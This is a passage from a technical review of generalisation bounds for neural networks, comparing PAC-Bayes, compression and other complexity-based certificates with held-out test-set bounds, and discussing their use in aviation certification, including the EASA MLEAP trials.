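2. Train the posterior, starting from the prior. Each weight has a mean and a standard deviation, so there are twice as many numbers to learn. At every step the program draws a set of weights, calculates the objective on a batch of images, and adjusts the means and standard deviations to reduce it.
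3. Estimate the training error. Nobody can calculate the average over all possible weights exactly, so the researchers drew 150,000 samples. A second application of the kl gives an upper limit on R̂(Q) that fails with probability at most δ′. At a measured error of 2% and δ′ = 0.01, this adds about 0.12 percentage points.
4. Invert the kl, with this upper limit as the training error. The result is valid with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′.

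The objective in step 2 can't be the error rate, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no answer and so doesn't show which direction reduces the error. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained with a smooth loss, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and used the error rate for the final certificate. They also replaced the explicit formula with (√(R̂(Q) + B) + √B)², which is tighter when the true risk is below 25%. In the example above, it gives 7.5% instead of 12.1%.

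They needed no validation set to choose the training settings, because they could pick the run with the best certificate. This requires a union bound over the runs, but even 42 million combinations of settings would add only 17.6 nats to the divergence.

The main difficulty is that the divergence tends to dominate the objective, so the posterior can't move far from the prior. Developers can give the divergence less weight during training, but they must still count it in full when they calculate the certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that reducing the weight produced more accurate networks but worse certificates.

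### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the randomised network. Developers could freeze the distribution Q before approval, but they would still have to justify a landing aid that can give two different answers to the same image. The certified error is also an average over the weights drawn from Q, and some of those weights may have a much higher error than the average.

One could instead install the network whose weights are the means of Q, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. This network is often more accurate than the randomised one. In one MNIST experiment with a prior that used no data, it got 5.6% of test images wrong, compared with 9.2% for the randomised network.

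The guarantee for the randomised network also gives one for a vote over all the weights in Q. If the vote is wrong on an image, the right answer had no more than half the votes, so the randomised network errs on that image with probability at least ½. The vote's true risk is therefore at most 2R(Q). In the example, the certified error rises from 6.2% to 12.4%, even though voting usually reduces errors in practice.

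Developers can also draw one set of weights from Q and freeze it. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the data and this draw, the resulting network satisfies

kl( R̂(w) ‖ R(w) ) ≤ ( ln(Q(w)/Q₀(w)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The proof uses the fact that the average of exp(n · kl) · Q₀(w)/Q(w) over Q equals the average of exp(n · kl) over Q₀, which steps 1 and 2 above already bound. The logarithm of Q(w)/Q₀(w) varies around KL(Q‖Q₀). If the two distributions differ only in their means and the divergence is 1,000, its standard deviation is about 45, so the certificate changes little. The frozen weights contain the random noise from the draw, which reduces accuracy. The guarantee also covers only one draw, so a team that draws 100 networks and keeps the best must use δ/100 for each.

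None of these results certifies a network trained in the ordinary way. Deterministic PAC-Bayes bounds do apply to the original network, but Valle-Pérez and Louis found in their 2020 review that existing ones were vacuous or might not be very tight. They also note that Nagarajan and Kolter extended their negative result on uniform convergence to the standard bounds of this type.

### Priors learned from part of the data

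A prior centred on random weights is a poor guess about where training will end. A better prior has to come from data, but the proof requires it to be independent of the data used for the bound. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) uses the usual solution, which is to split the data in two, train the prior on the first part and evaluate the bound on the second. The theorem then holds with n replaced by n₂, the number of images in the second part, and R̂(Q) is the error on those images alone.

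Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior's means on 50% or 70% of the images by ordinary methods, then trained the posterior on all of them. For one network on MNIST, this reduced the divergence between posterior and prior from 0.14 to 0.001 nats per example. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) shows that such a prior can turn a vacuous bound into a non-vacuous one, even though it leaves fewer examples for the risk estimate.

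In theory, a prior may also depend on the operating distribution, but *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) points out that priors built from the true risk can't be used in practice because the true risk is unknown. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) proves that a prior may use the same data as the bound if a differentially private method selects it, although the resulting bound is weaker. According to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, however, the training method used in that work was known to be private only in the limit of infinitely long training.

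A bound with a learned prior is arguably still a complexity-based bound. The final network is trained on every image, including those on which the developers evaluate the bound, which a held-out bound would not permit. The bound also grows with the divergence, which measures how much the network changed after the prior was fixed. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues describe their methods as promising candidates for "self-certified" learning, in which developers use one data set both to train and to certify a network. On CIFAR-10, training the posterior on all the images reduced the test error by as much as two percentage points compared with the prior.

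The opposite view is that the second part of the data is effectively a held-out set. If the posterior equals the prior, the divergence is zero and the theorem becomes a held-out bound for the prior, with ln(2√n₂/δ) where Hoeffding's inequality has ln(1/δ). In some of the MNIST results, the divergence was nearly zero and the posterior made as many test errors as the prior's mean network, so almost all the learning had taken place on the first part.

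In an invented example, developers train a prior on 25,000 images, and its mean network gets 2.5% of another 25,000 wrong. With δ = 0.01, the exact binomial limit for that network is about 2.7%. They then train a posterior on all 50,000 images, which lowers the error on the second half to 2.2%, at a divergence from the prior of 50 nats. The PAC-Bayes certificate is 3.4%, which is worse than the 2.7% limit even though the new network is probably better. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) compares PAC-Bayes certificates that use all the data with held-out bounds on real networks.

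Both descriptions are correct, and the divergence shows which fits better in a given case. The second description matters in practice to an auditor because it means the developers must protect the second part of the data as strictly as a test set until the prior is fixed. If those images influenced the prior, the bound is invalid.

### Bounds from compressed networks

Developers who want a certificate for one specific network can use the weighted union bound if the network belongs to a countable class. They then need weights Q₀(f) that are large for the networks training tends to find, and they can derive these weights from file sizes.

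Suppose a program can write every network in the class as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If f takes L(f) bits, the sum of 2^(−L(f)) over all networks is at most 1. (Toss a coin repeatedly, and 2^(−L(f)) is the probability of producing exactly the string for f. No two strings can occur in the same sequence of tosses.) The developers can therefore set Q₀(f) = 2^(−L(f)), which gives the compression bound, also called the Occam bound:

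R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (L(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

L(f) is the compressed size of the trained network, unlike the count of bits in the previous section. Other networks in the class may need far more bits. The developers must fix the compression program in advance, and if its files don't mark their own end, the developers must also encode the file's length. For a file of C bits, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by replacing L(f) ln 2 with C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

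Several techniques make the file shorter:

- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer possible values. An arithmetic coder then uses fewer bits for values that occur often.
- Low-rank training writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a change of rank 4 needs only 8,000 numbers.
- Subspace training keeps the random starting weights θ₀ and learns θ = θ₀ + Pw, where P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of numbers. A seed for the random number generator reproduces θ₀ and P, so the file contains little more than w.

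With 50,000 images and δ = 0.01, reducing a million weights from 32 bits to 2 bits each lowers ε only from 14.9 to 3.7, which is still vacuous. Training 1,000 numbers in a random subspace instead, and storing each in 4 bits, lowers ε to 0.17. But such a restricted network may fit the training images less well, which raises the first term of the bound.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied this idea to networks that were trained normally and then compressed. The bounds were non-vacuous but far from tight. The researchers calculated that a sharp bound would require compressing a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy to about 30 KiB, roughly a tenth of the size they had achieved. This is consistent with the small-kl form of the bound, which gives a certified error of about 32% for a file of that size and about 1.28 million training images,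 compared with a test error of 30%.

Valle-Pérez and Louis see it as a disadvantage that compression bounds apply only to the compressed network. This may not matter in aviation, where developers often compress a network anyway to fit the aircraft's computer. If they install the same compressed network for which they calculated the bound, the bound applies to the network in use.

Researchers also dispute what these bounds explain. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) argues that compression alone is enough to explain many of the ways neural networks generalise. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, objects that a bound which tolerates a large training error in the compressed network arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme. It also reports that the divergence in these bounds hardly changed with the size of the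 training set, although a measure of generalisation should reflect how more data makes a problem easier. The objection is about whether the bounds explain why the original network generalises, so it doesn't affect the validity of a certificate for the compressed one.

### Counting functions instead of weights

Many weight settings produce the same function, so a divergence between distributions over weights can be large even if the network's behaviour has barely changed. Valle-Pérez and Louis show that the divergence between the corresponding distributions over functions is never larger and is often much smaller.

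Their own bound uses this fact for tasks with two possible answers. The prior Q₀(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. Let C be the set of all functions that give the right answer on every training example. Q₀(C), the marginal likelihood, is then the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. If the learning algorithm picks a function at random from C, in proportion to Q₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the data and 1 − γ over this choice,

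−ln(1 − R(f)) < ( ln(1/Q₀(C)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1).

This bound is closely related to the PAC-Bayes theorem. The posterior is the prior restricted to C and rescaled, so its divergence from the prior is ln(1/Q₀(C)). The training error is zero, so the kl term is kl(0‖R), which equals −ln(1 − R). The extra term with γ makes the guarantee apply to a single function instead of a randomised network.

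If random weights fit 10,000 training images with probability Q₀(C) = e^(−1,000), the certified error is 9.7% for δ = γ = 0.01. If the labels are random, all 2ⁿ labellings are equally likely, and their probabilities under the prior add up to 1. Q₀(C) is therefore 2^(−n) on average, and the bound is almost always close to 50% (the error rate of guessing) or higher. The bound thus distinguishes true labels from random ones, which bounds based only on the size of the model class cannot do.

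Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound on 19 network designs and five image collections, which they reduced to two classes. The bound changed with the test error when they randomised more labels, changed the data set or added training examples. *Position* also found the bound tight on two-class data and reported that it put three data sets in the right order. Valle-Pérez and Louis also prove that, under some further assumptions, if the average error falls as a power of n, the bound falls at the same rate.

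The bound still isn't a certificate for an ordinary trained network. Gradient descent doesn't pick functions at random from C, although the researchers cite experiments in which it came close. To calculate Q₀(C), they approximate the network by an infinitely wide one, whose outputs under random weights follow a Gaussian process, and then approximate the probability itself. They acknowledge they have no rigorous limits on the errors these approximations introduce. Computing time grows with the cube of n, which restricts the method to about 100,000 examples.

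### Language models and dependent data

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Successive tokens in a document depend on one another, so the bounds above don't apply to them directly. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated each document as one independent example. A collection contains far fewer documents than tokens, so the bound required extreme compression. Lotfi and colleagues combined low-rank and subspace training, and had to train the models from scratch in this form. They reported that the model with the best bound wrote ungrammatical text.

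Lotfi and colleagues replaced independence with a weaker property. Given the text so far, the next token has some probability distribution, and the model has an expected loss under it. The actual loss differs from this expected loss by an amount that averages zero, whatever the earlier text was. Sums of such differences form a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits them in much the same way as Hoeffding's inequality limits sums of independent terms. For a sequence of m tokens and a model h that takes L(h) bits, with probability at least 1 − δ,

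average expected loss ≤ average measured loss + Δ · √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Δ is the range of the loss, or its root mean square if the range varies between tokens. The usual loss, −log₂ of the probability given to the correct token, has no upper limit. To limit it, Lotfi and colleagues mix the model's prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which gets a small weight α. With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.01, the range is about 22 bits. They have the model set α separately for each token, which tightens the bound. For yes-or-no errors, the range is 1.

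A model trained on more tokens needs less compression for a non-vacuous bound. If a model has seven billion weights stored in 2 bits each, the square-root term in the bound is about 0.73 for nine billion tokens, but only 0.06 for 1.2 trillion. With the larger number of tokens, quantisation after training can be enough, without changes to the training itself. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds in this way for LLaMA2 models with up to 70 billion weights.

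The gain comes with a weaker claim, because the bound covers only contexts that occurred in the text. Its left-hand side measures how well the model would predict new next tokens drawn for those contexts, averaged over the contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that many different tokens can follow a typical context, so a model can't succeed by memorising. For GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of the bounded quantity had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is evidence that the quantity is a useful measure, though it doesn't prove how well a model will predict new text.

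Camera images from the same approach also depend on one another, and the same argument would let developers count frames instead of approaches. However, the resulting bound would apply to what the next frame might have shown on approaches already flown, while an aviation authority needs a limit on the error rate on future approaches.

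## Computed values of both kinds of bound on the same networks

Researchers usually try out bounds based on training data on public data sets. Each has a standard test set, so anyone can calculate the held-out bound for the same network and compare the two values. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 and 10,000. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers commonly use its official validation set of 50,000 photographs for testing.

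The held-out bounds below are exact binomial limits with 95% confidence, unless another level is given. The limit is at most about 0.8 percentage points above the measured error on 10,000 test images, and at most 0.4 on 50,000. The comparison favours held-out bounds because they use additional labelled data, which a bound based on training data does not need. It also favours them by assuming that nobody used the test images to choose the network, which is doubtful for such popular data sets.

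### From MNIST to ImageNet

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy calculated a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for networks with many more weights than training examples. They reduced MNIST to two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then searched near its weights for the randomised network with the lowest bound on the error. With one hidden layer of 600 units, the PAC-Bayes bound on the error was 16.1% and the test error was 3.4%. The held-out bound for the same network is 3.7%. When they trained on random labels, the PAC-Bayes bound was correct but vacuous, because it exceeded 100%.

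Two years later, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* used a compression method to obtain the first non-vacuous guarantees for realistic network designs on ImageNet. The certified error for a compressed MobileNet, a network designed for phones, was 96.5%, only 3.4 percentage points better than the 99.9% error from guessing among 1,000 classes. The experiments also showed that networks which overfit more need more bits to describe. Compressed size is therefore somewhat informative about generalisation, even where the bound is far too loose for engineering use.

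Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained bounds much closer to the test error by training the prior on part of the data. Their best certified errors were about 1.5% on MNIST and 16.7% on CIFAR-10, for randomised networks with test errors of roughly 1% and 15%.

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) gives values for both kinds of prior, which shows how much of the improvement came from the learned prior. On CIFAR-10, the certified error was 58.2% with a prior that used no data and 16.6% with a prior trained on part of the data. On ImageNet, the values were 93.5% and 40.9%. Better compression had therefore lowered the ImageNet value by only three points since the MobileNet result, while the learned prior lowered it by more than fifty. As the previous section explained, a bound with a learned prior uses the rest of the data much as a held-out bound would,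 so the certificates on these data sets become useful only when they start to resemble held-out bounds.

### A machine-checked comparison on EMNIST

A bound can also fail because its proof or implementation contains a mistake. To guard against this, programmers have proved both kinds of bound in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. They applied the bounds to EMNIST digits, a dataset like MNIST but larger, with 240,000 training images and 40,000 test images.

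Their network had one hidden layer of only ten units. They trained one version with 2-bit weights, which took 15,944 bits to describe, and another with 16-bit weights, which took 127,104 bits. They computed the bound based on training data using a union bound over all settings of the weights. They set the failure probability at one in a billion, much lower than usual.

The 2-bit network had the best certified accuracy from the training data, at 77%, and its certified accuracy from the test data was 91%. The 16-bit network was more accurate and had the best certified accuracy from the test data, at 94%, but its certified accuracy from the training data was only 53%. A developer who relied on the training data to choose between them would therefore have preferred the less accurate network.

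Each network performed almost equally well on training and test images, with a difference of about 0.1 points. The union bound allowed for a gap of 15.2 points in the 2-bit network and 42.9 points in the 16-bit network, while Hoeffding's inequality allowed for 1.6 points in both. The union bound would match those 1.6 points only if about 150 bits were enough to specify any network in the class.

The machine-checked proof treats the training program as an unknown function from data to weights, so it also covers networks trained with ordinary software. It assumes two textbook inequalities. A small unverified program fed the images to the network and counted the correct answers. An auditor would still have to check that program, and would also have to establish that the images were independent draws from the operating distribution, which no proof assistant can do.

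### Language models

Bounds for language models are usually on the number of bits needed to encode the next token. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* gives a certificate of about 12.1 bits per token for a small GPT-2. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,000 or so tokens takes 15.6 bits, and an ordinarily trained model of this size takes fewer than 5. The certificate is therefore non-vacuous, but most of what the model had learned was lost in the compression or in the allowance.

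A held-out bound is much tighter here. The loss, when smoothed as in the previous section, ranges over about 22 bits. With 10,000 independent documents withheld from training, Hoeffding's inequality then gives an allowance of only 0.3 bits for the average loss per document.

The later bounds by Lotfi and colleagues count tokens instead of documents. For a model with 70 billion weights stored in 2 bits each and trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, the allowance for yes-or-no errors is about 20 percentage points. This bound covers only new tokens in contexts from the training data. The held-out bound applies to new documents, and its allowance for yes-or-no errors is 1.2 percentage points when 10,000 documents are held out.

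*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) examines how such bounds change as models grow. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computing typically train on about 20 tokens per weight, whatever the model's size. At 4 bits per weight, the formula of the previous section therefore gives the same allowance, 26 percentage points, for small and large models. The paper's bound replaces the range of the loss with its measured variance, as the empirical Bernstein bound does for independent data. This bound becomes tighter with scale, even at a fixed number of tokens per weight, because larger models have a smaller variance and lose less accuracy when their weights are stored in few bits. This may explain why larger models generalise better, though the guarantee still applies to the compressed model.

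### The partition bound for unmodified networks

All the certificates based on training data so far apply to randomised, compressed or very small networks. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report values for 30 standard ImageNet networks exactly as their developers released them, with up to 645 million weights. They first published the work in March 2025 and revised it in June 2026. The method has four steps:

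1. Choose 200 points, called centroids, in the space of images. Assign every possible image to the nearest one, which divides the space into 200 regions.
2. Count how many training images fall into each region.
3. Calculate an allowance from these counts. One part of it is smallest when the images are spread evenly over the regions, and another part grows with the number of regions that contain images.
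4. Add the allowance to the network's training error.

The researchers tried three ways to choose the regions. Random centroids in the space of images gave an allowance of 36.7 points. Random centroids in the internal features of another trained network, ResNet-18, gave 32.0 points. Centroids calculated by clustering ImageNet's 50,000 validation images gave the smallest allowance, 26.5 points. Little further improvement is possible with 200 regions, because the formula gives about 26 points even if every region contains the same number of images.

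The best result was for a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It misclassified 3.5% of the training images and 20.3% of the validation images, and its certified error was 30.0%. The certified error depends on the validation images, although the clustering does not use their labels. If the same images serve as a labelled test set, the held-out bound is 20.6%. Even if somebody had used them to choose this network from a million candidates, the union bound would raise the held-out bound only to 21.3%.

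The more serious problem is that the theorem can't be correct as stated. Than and Phan state it for any distribution and any model, including one that depends on the training set. But the allowance depends only on the number of images in each region, so it is the same for all networks, even one that has memorised its training images. Zhang and colleagues showed that an Inception network can reach 95.2% training accuracy on ImageNet images with random labels. Its training error is 4.8%, so the certified error would be 31.3%, but its true error is 99.9%, the same as guessing.

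The mistake appears to be in how the proof handles the trained network's dependence on its data. For an arbitrary network v, the proof treats the training images in each region as independent draws, given v. This is correct if v was fixed in advance, but a trained network's weights carry information about which images were in the training set, so the independence assumption fails. If the network memorises, its average loss on those images is close to zero, however large its average loss is on other images from the same region.

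The calculated bounds for all 30 networks that Than and Phan examined are above the test errors, so their results don't show the failure. But a certifier can't accept a bound just because it was high enough for networks that had already been tested. If the theorem is restricted to networks fixed before the data were drawn, it is valid but unnecessary, because Hoeffding's inequality would give an allowance of about 0.1 percentage points with 1.28 million fresh images.

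*Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach that also leaves the network unmodified, and reports a bound that agrees with the test error on MNIST to within 22% on average. However, the formula uses the labelled test images, so it doesn't limit the error on other images.

### The values compared

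The table lists the certificates and the held-out bounds. For EMNIST, both use a failure probability of one in a billion, and the held-out values are slightly tighter than the published ones because they use the exact binomial limit instead of Hoeffding's inequality.

| Source | Data and network | Certified from training data | Test error, and held-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST in two classes, randomised | 16.1% | 3.4%, bound 3.7% |
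| *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* | ImageNet, compressed MobileNet | 96.5% | Bound at most 0.4 points above test error |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, randomised, learned prior | 1.5% | About 1%, bound 1.2% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, randomised, learned prior | 16.7% | About 15%, bound 15.6% |
| *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds* | ImageNet, compressed MobileViT, learned prior | 40.9% | Bound at most 0.4 points above test error |
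| Machine-checked proof | EMNIST, 2-bit weights | 22.7% | 7.4%, bound 8.2% |
| Machine-checked proof | EMNIST, 16-bit weights | 47.1% | 4.3%, bound 4.9% |
| *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* | Web text, compressed GPT-2 | 12.1 bits per token | Bound 0.3 bits above test loss, from 10,000 documents |
| Than and Phan | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 39.6% (proof flawed) | 23.9%, bound 24.2% |
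| Than and Phan | ImageNet, vision transformer | 30.0% (proof flawed) | 20.3%, bound 20.6% |

The held-out bound is lower than the complexity-based bound in every row. Where the test error is given, the difference is about one percentage point or less for the randomised networks with learned priors, and more than 12 percentage points for the other valid certificates expressed as error rates.

A fair comparison should also account for the images that held-out testing removes from training. Suppose a team has only the 60,000 MNIST training images and sets 10,000 of them aside for testing. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the test error on MNIST fell roughly as n^(−0.43). At that rate, training on 50,000 images instead of 60,000 would raise a true error of 1% to about 1.08%. The held-out bound would then typically be about 1.3%, still below the 1.5% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified with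 all the images. With this much data, holding out a sixth of it gives a better guarantee despite the slightly higher error.

### When data are scarce

Withholding data does much more harm when there are only a few dozen examples. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) examines whether PAC-Bayes bounds can be tighter than test-set bounds on data sets of about 30 to 60 examples.

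In a hypothetical case of this size, a team has 60 independent examples, and a network trained on all of them would have a true error of 5%. If the team withholds half for testing, and error changes with n as in the MNIST experiment, the network trained on the other 30 has a true error of about 6.7%. It will typically make two errors on the 30 test examples, which gives an exact upper limit of 16.8% on its true error with 90% confidence. If the team instead trains a randomised network on all 60 examples, with a training error of 3% and a divergence from the prior of 1 nat, the PAC-Bayes certificate is 17.2%. The two guarantees are almost equal, but the team gets a worse network by withholding data.

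With so few examples, the ln(2√n) term in the PAC-Bayes theorem raises the certificate from 12.3% to 17.2%, though it hardly matters for 50,000 images. Langford asked in 2002 whether a better proof could remove this term.

The usual proof works with any convex function that compares the measured error with the true error, and the small kl is one such function. Foong and colleagues prove that no such function chosen before seeing the data can give a better bound, on average over data sets, than the kl bound without the extra term. They came close to this limit in some numerical experiments by representing the function with a small neural network, but they did not prove that it can always be reached.

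This limit also shows how PAC-Bayes compares with a test set. If training leaves the prior unchanged, the best conceivable PAC-Bayes bound of this type becomes the Chernoff bound, the held-out bound that Langford derived with Markov's inequality, so it can't match the tighter exact binomial bound. For two errors in 30 examples and 90% confidence, the Chernoff bound is 20.7% and the exact bound is 16.8%. Closing this gap would require a different kind of proof.

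They then tested how good the bounds could be in the most favourable circumstances. They generated many artificial classification tasks with a single input variable and trained a system across them to choose the prior, learning method and form of bound that would make the bound as low as possible. PAC-Bayes competed with the Chernoff bound, but the exact binomial limit still gave better guarantees. This agrees with Langford's earlier finding that test-set bounds did better on real data sets of about 145 examples.

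For a team that wants the lowest guaranteed error, withholding a test set therefore seems better even with 30 to 60 examples, though no longer by much. For a team that wants the lowest actual error, training on every example is better whenever the network would still improve considerably with the extra data. Such small numbers can also matter in projects with large image collections, because nearly identical images from 50 flights may provide little more information than 50 independent examples.

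### Predicting which network does better

A loose bound might still be useful to an engineer if it identified the better of two networks. Whether it does this is separate from whether it certifies an error rate. Bounds of 300% for a good network and 200% for a worse one can both be valid, even though they rank the networks wrongly. A quantity that ranks networks perfectly also doesn't necessarily limit the error of any of them.

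Jiang and colleagues examined the ranking question by training convolutional networks, a common design for images, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They varied width, depth, batch size, learning rate, optimisation method, weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training), and trained each network until its training loss reached a fixed threshold. For each complexity measure, they compared the networks' ranking by that measure with their ranking by generalisation gap.

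Their score was Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a completely reversed ranking scores −1, and a measure unrelated to the gap scores about 0.

A measure can do well on this score for the wrong reason. The researchers imagine a measure that reflects only a network's depth and is otherwise random. Because depth affects the gap, it would score 0.362, even though it couldn't predict how the gap differs among networks of equal depth. They therefore also compared networks that differed in just one setting, calculated the correlation for each setting separately and averaged the results. The imaginary measure gets only 0.11 on this stricter score.

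Many measures based on the size of the weights correlated negatively with the gap, especially when training included a lot of randomness. The product of the spectral norms, the main factor in the bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, had a very strong negative correlation, so among networks trained in different ways, those with a larger product tended to generalise better. Measures related to PAC-Bayes did best. They reflect how flat the training loss is around the trained weights, meaning how far the weights can be disturbed before the network makes more errors on its training data. Some measures based on the training process, such as its speed and the noise in its steps, also had some success.

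An average can hide settings in which a measure always fails, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues looked at the worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They compared 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of experiments. The two networks in each pair differed in one setting, such as having three layers instead of four. They trained each version ten times from different random starting points and recorded how often the measure predicted the wrong direction of change. They excluded pairs whose true difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

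For every one of the 24 measures, they found at least one change of setting for which it was wrong every time. The results differed by type of change:

- Training set size: most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. But some based on the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a layer) increased in some cases, mostly for shallow, narrow networks.
- Depth: most measures often failed. On CIFAR-10, none did much better on average than a coin toss, although a few PAC-Bayes measures worked well for certain changes.
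- Width: only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than chance, because all the networks already had far more weights than they needed. Every measure failed in some of those that remained.
- Learning rate: measures based on norms did better than the others, in contrast to their poor results elsewhere.

Dziugaite and colleagues use linear classifiers to explain how a correct bound can mislead in this way. One common training method chooses the smallest weights that clearly separate the training data, and the size of those weights gives a valid bound on the error. But multiplying all the weights by ten afterwards changes none of the classifier's answers. The size of the weights therefore doesn't itself cause the error, and it is informative only because of how the training method and the data produced it. If an engineer changes the training method, the relationship between the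 size of the weights and the error may disappear.

It is debatable whether one total failure should count so heavily against a measure. Valle-Pérez and Louis argue that the right test depends on the application. They also note that Jiang and colleagues varied only the width and depth of a single design and didn't systematically vary the data. The two large studies also used different networks, mostly with dropout in one and without it in the other, so their detailed scores aren't directly comparable. Both still found that spectral measures performed badly and that flatness-based PAC-Bayes measures performed comparatively well on average.

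The partition bound ranks networks by training error alone, because its allowance is the same for every network. In Than and Phan's figures, the bound and the training error therefore have the same correlation with test error, 0.79. Of the 30 networks, a vision transformer has the lowest training error, 3.5%, and therefore the best certified error, but it gets 20.3% of the validation images wrong. The largest RegNet, a convolutional network, gets only 11.8% wrong, even though its training error of 5.6% gives it a worse certified error.

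They obtain a correlation of 0.99 with a more detailed version of the bound that includes the network's error in each region. But they estimate those errors from the labelled validation images, which they also use to measure the test error they want to predict. An engineer who has these labels can rank the networks directly by their validation errors. Calculating the training error of the largest RegNet took 58 hours on one graphics processor, and running the same network on the 50,000 validation images would take a little over two hours.

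## Trials of generalisation bounds on aviation networks

The benchmarks in the previous section have tens of thousands of labelled images or more, but aviation projects often have fewer. Between May 2022 and May 2024, the MLEAP project calculated bounds for networks that perform three aviation tasks: keeping drones clear of other aircraft, finding damage on a fuselage, and transcribing air-traffic radio. Three organisations did the work for EASA, with €1.475 million from the European Union: Airbus Protect, an Airbus company specialising in risk management; LNE, a French testing and certification laboratory; and Numalis, which analyses neural networks with formal methods. EASA published their final report but does not necessarily share its views.

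### The grid of bounds

The researchers sorted the bounds in the literature with a grid that the EASA–Daedalean report of 2020 had begun. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023), a set of slides from the middle of the project, gives it in this form:

| | Depends on the training algorithm | Does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the data | PAC-Bayes | Rademacher complexity |
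| Does not depend on the data | Compression | VC dimension |

An engineer can calculate a VC bound before collecting any data. A PAC-Bayes bound uses the data and the result of training, and is more precise, according to the slides. Whether compression bounds also depend on the data is debatable, because the compressed size of a trained network depends on what it learned.

None of the four cells contains a held-out bound. The MLEAP Consortium selected 17 general bounds that suited its three tasks, and the final report describes 13. Galibert and colleagues calculated nine of them. They left out one that covers only two classes and one they expected to agree with a compression bound. They also replaced the kl form of the PAC-Bayes theorem with an explicit formula by Tolstikhin and Seldin, which is easier to calculate.

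### Why the project calculated no held-out bounds

The remaining option was Kawaguchi and colleagues' validation bound, whose allowance grows with the number of candidate models, |F|. Galibert and colleagues rejected it as vacuous, arguing that |F| is infinite because anyone can add a tiny number to a weight without changing the network's answers.

But F only has to contain the models the team chose between using validation data, not every model that training could have produced. If the team saved a single network, |F| is 1. With 10,000 validation images and 95% confidence, the allowance for yes-or-no errors is at most 1.2 percentage points.

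The final report also gives the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, under which ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) test examples keep the gap within ε. The researchers preferred other bounds because this one needs so much data, for example 265 million examples for ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. They describe the number as growing exponentially with the precision, but it grows only as 1/ε². They also state that ε = 0.01 at 90% confidence requires almost 50,000 examples, whereas the formula gives 15,000. None of the bounds they calculated instead came close to 0.0001.

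The trial therefore tested complexity-based bounds only. The held-out limits below are calculated from the test results in the final report.

### A trial on pictures of clothing

The researchers first tried the nine bounds on FashionMNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of clothing in ten classes. They used three convolutional networks with 1.2 to 8.3 million weights and three fully connected ones with 0.6 to 22.5 million. They calculated the bounds before training from assumed limits on quantities such as the size of the weights, then recalculated them after training, using measured values where they could.

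They measured performance by the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the network gives the right class probability p. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, so an allowance above 2.3 is useless. The table shows the lowest and highest values among the six networks, at 95% confidence.

| Basis of the bound | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
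| Size of the weights | 136 to 62,218 | 1.8 to 147 |
| Spread of the data and smoothness of the network | Not calculated | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| PAC-Bayes, Cantoni's form | 21 to 829 | 9.8 to 67 |
| PAC-Bayes, McAllester's form | 4 to 28 | 1.2 to 4.9 |
| PAC-Bayes, Tolstikhin and Seldin's form | 1,023 to 6,438 | 3 to 49 |
| Compression | 3 to 21 | 3 to 21 |
| Uniform stability | 11 | 11 |
| Stability of gradient descent | 1.8 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
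| Variability of the decision boundary | 10 | 10 |

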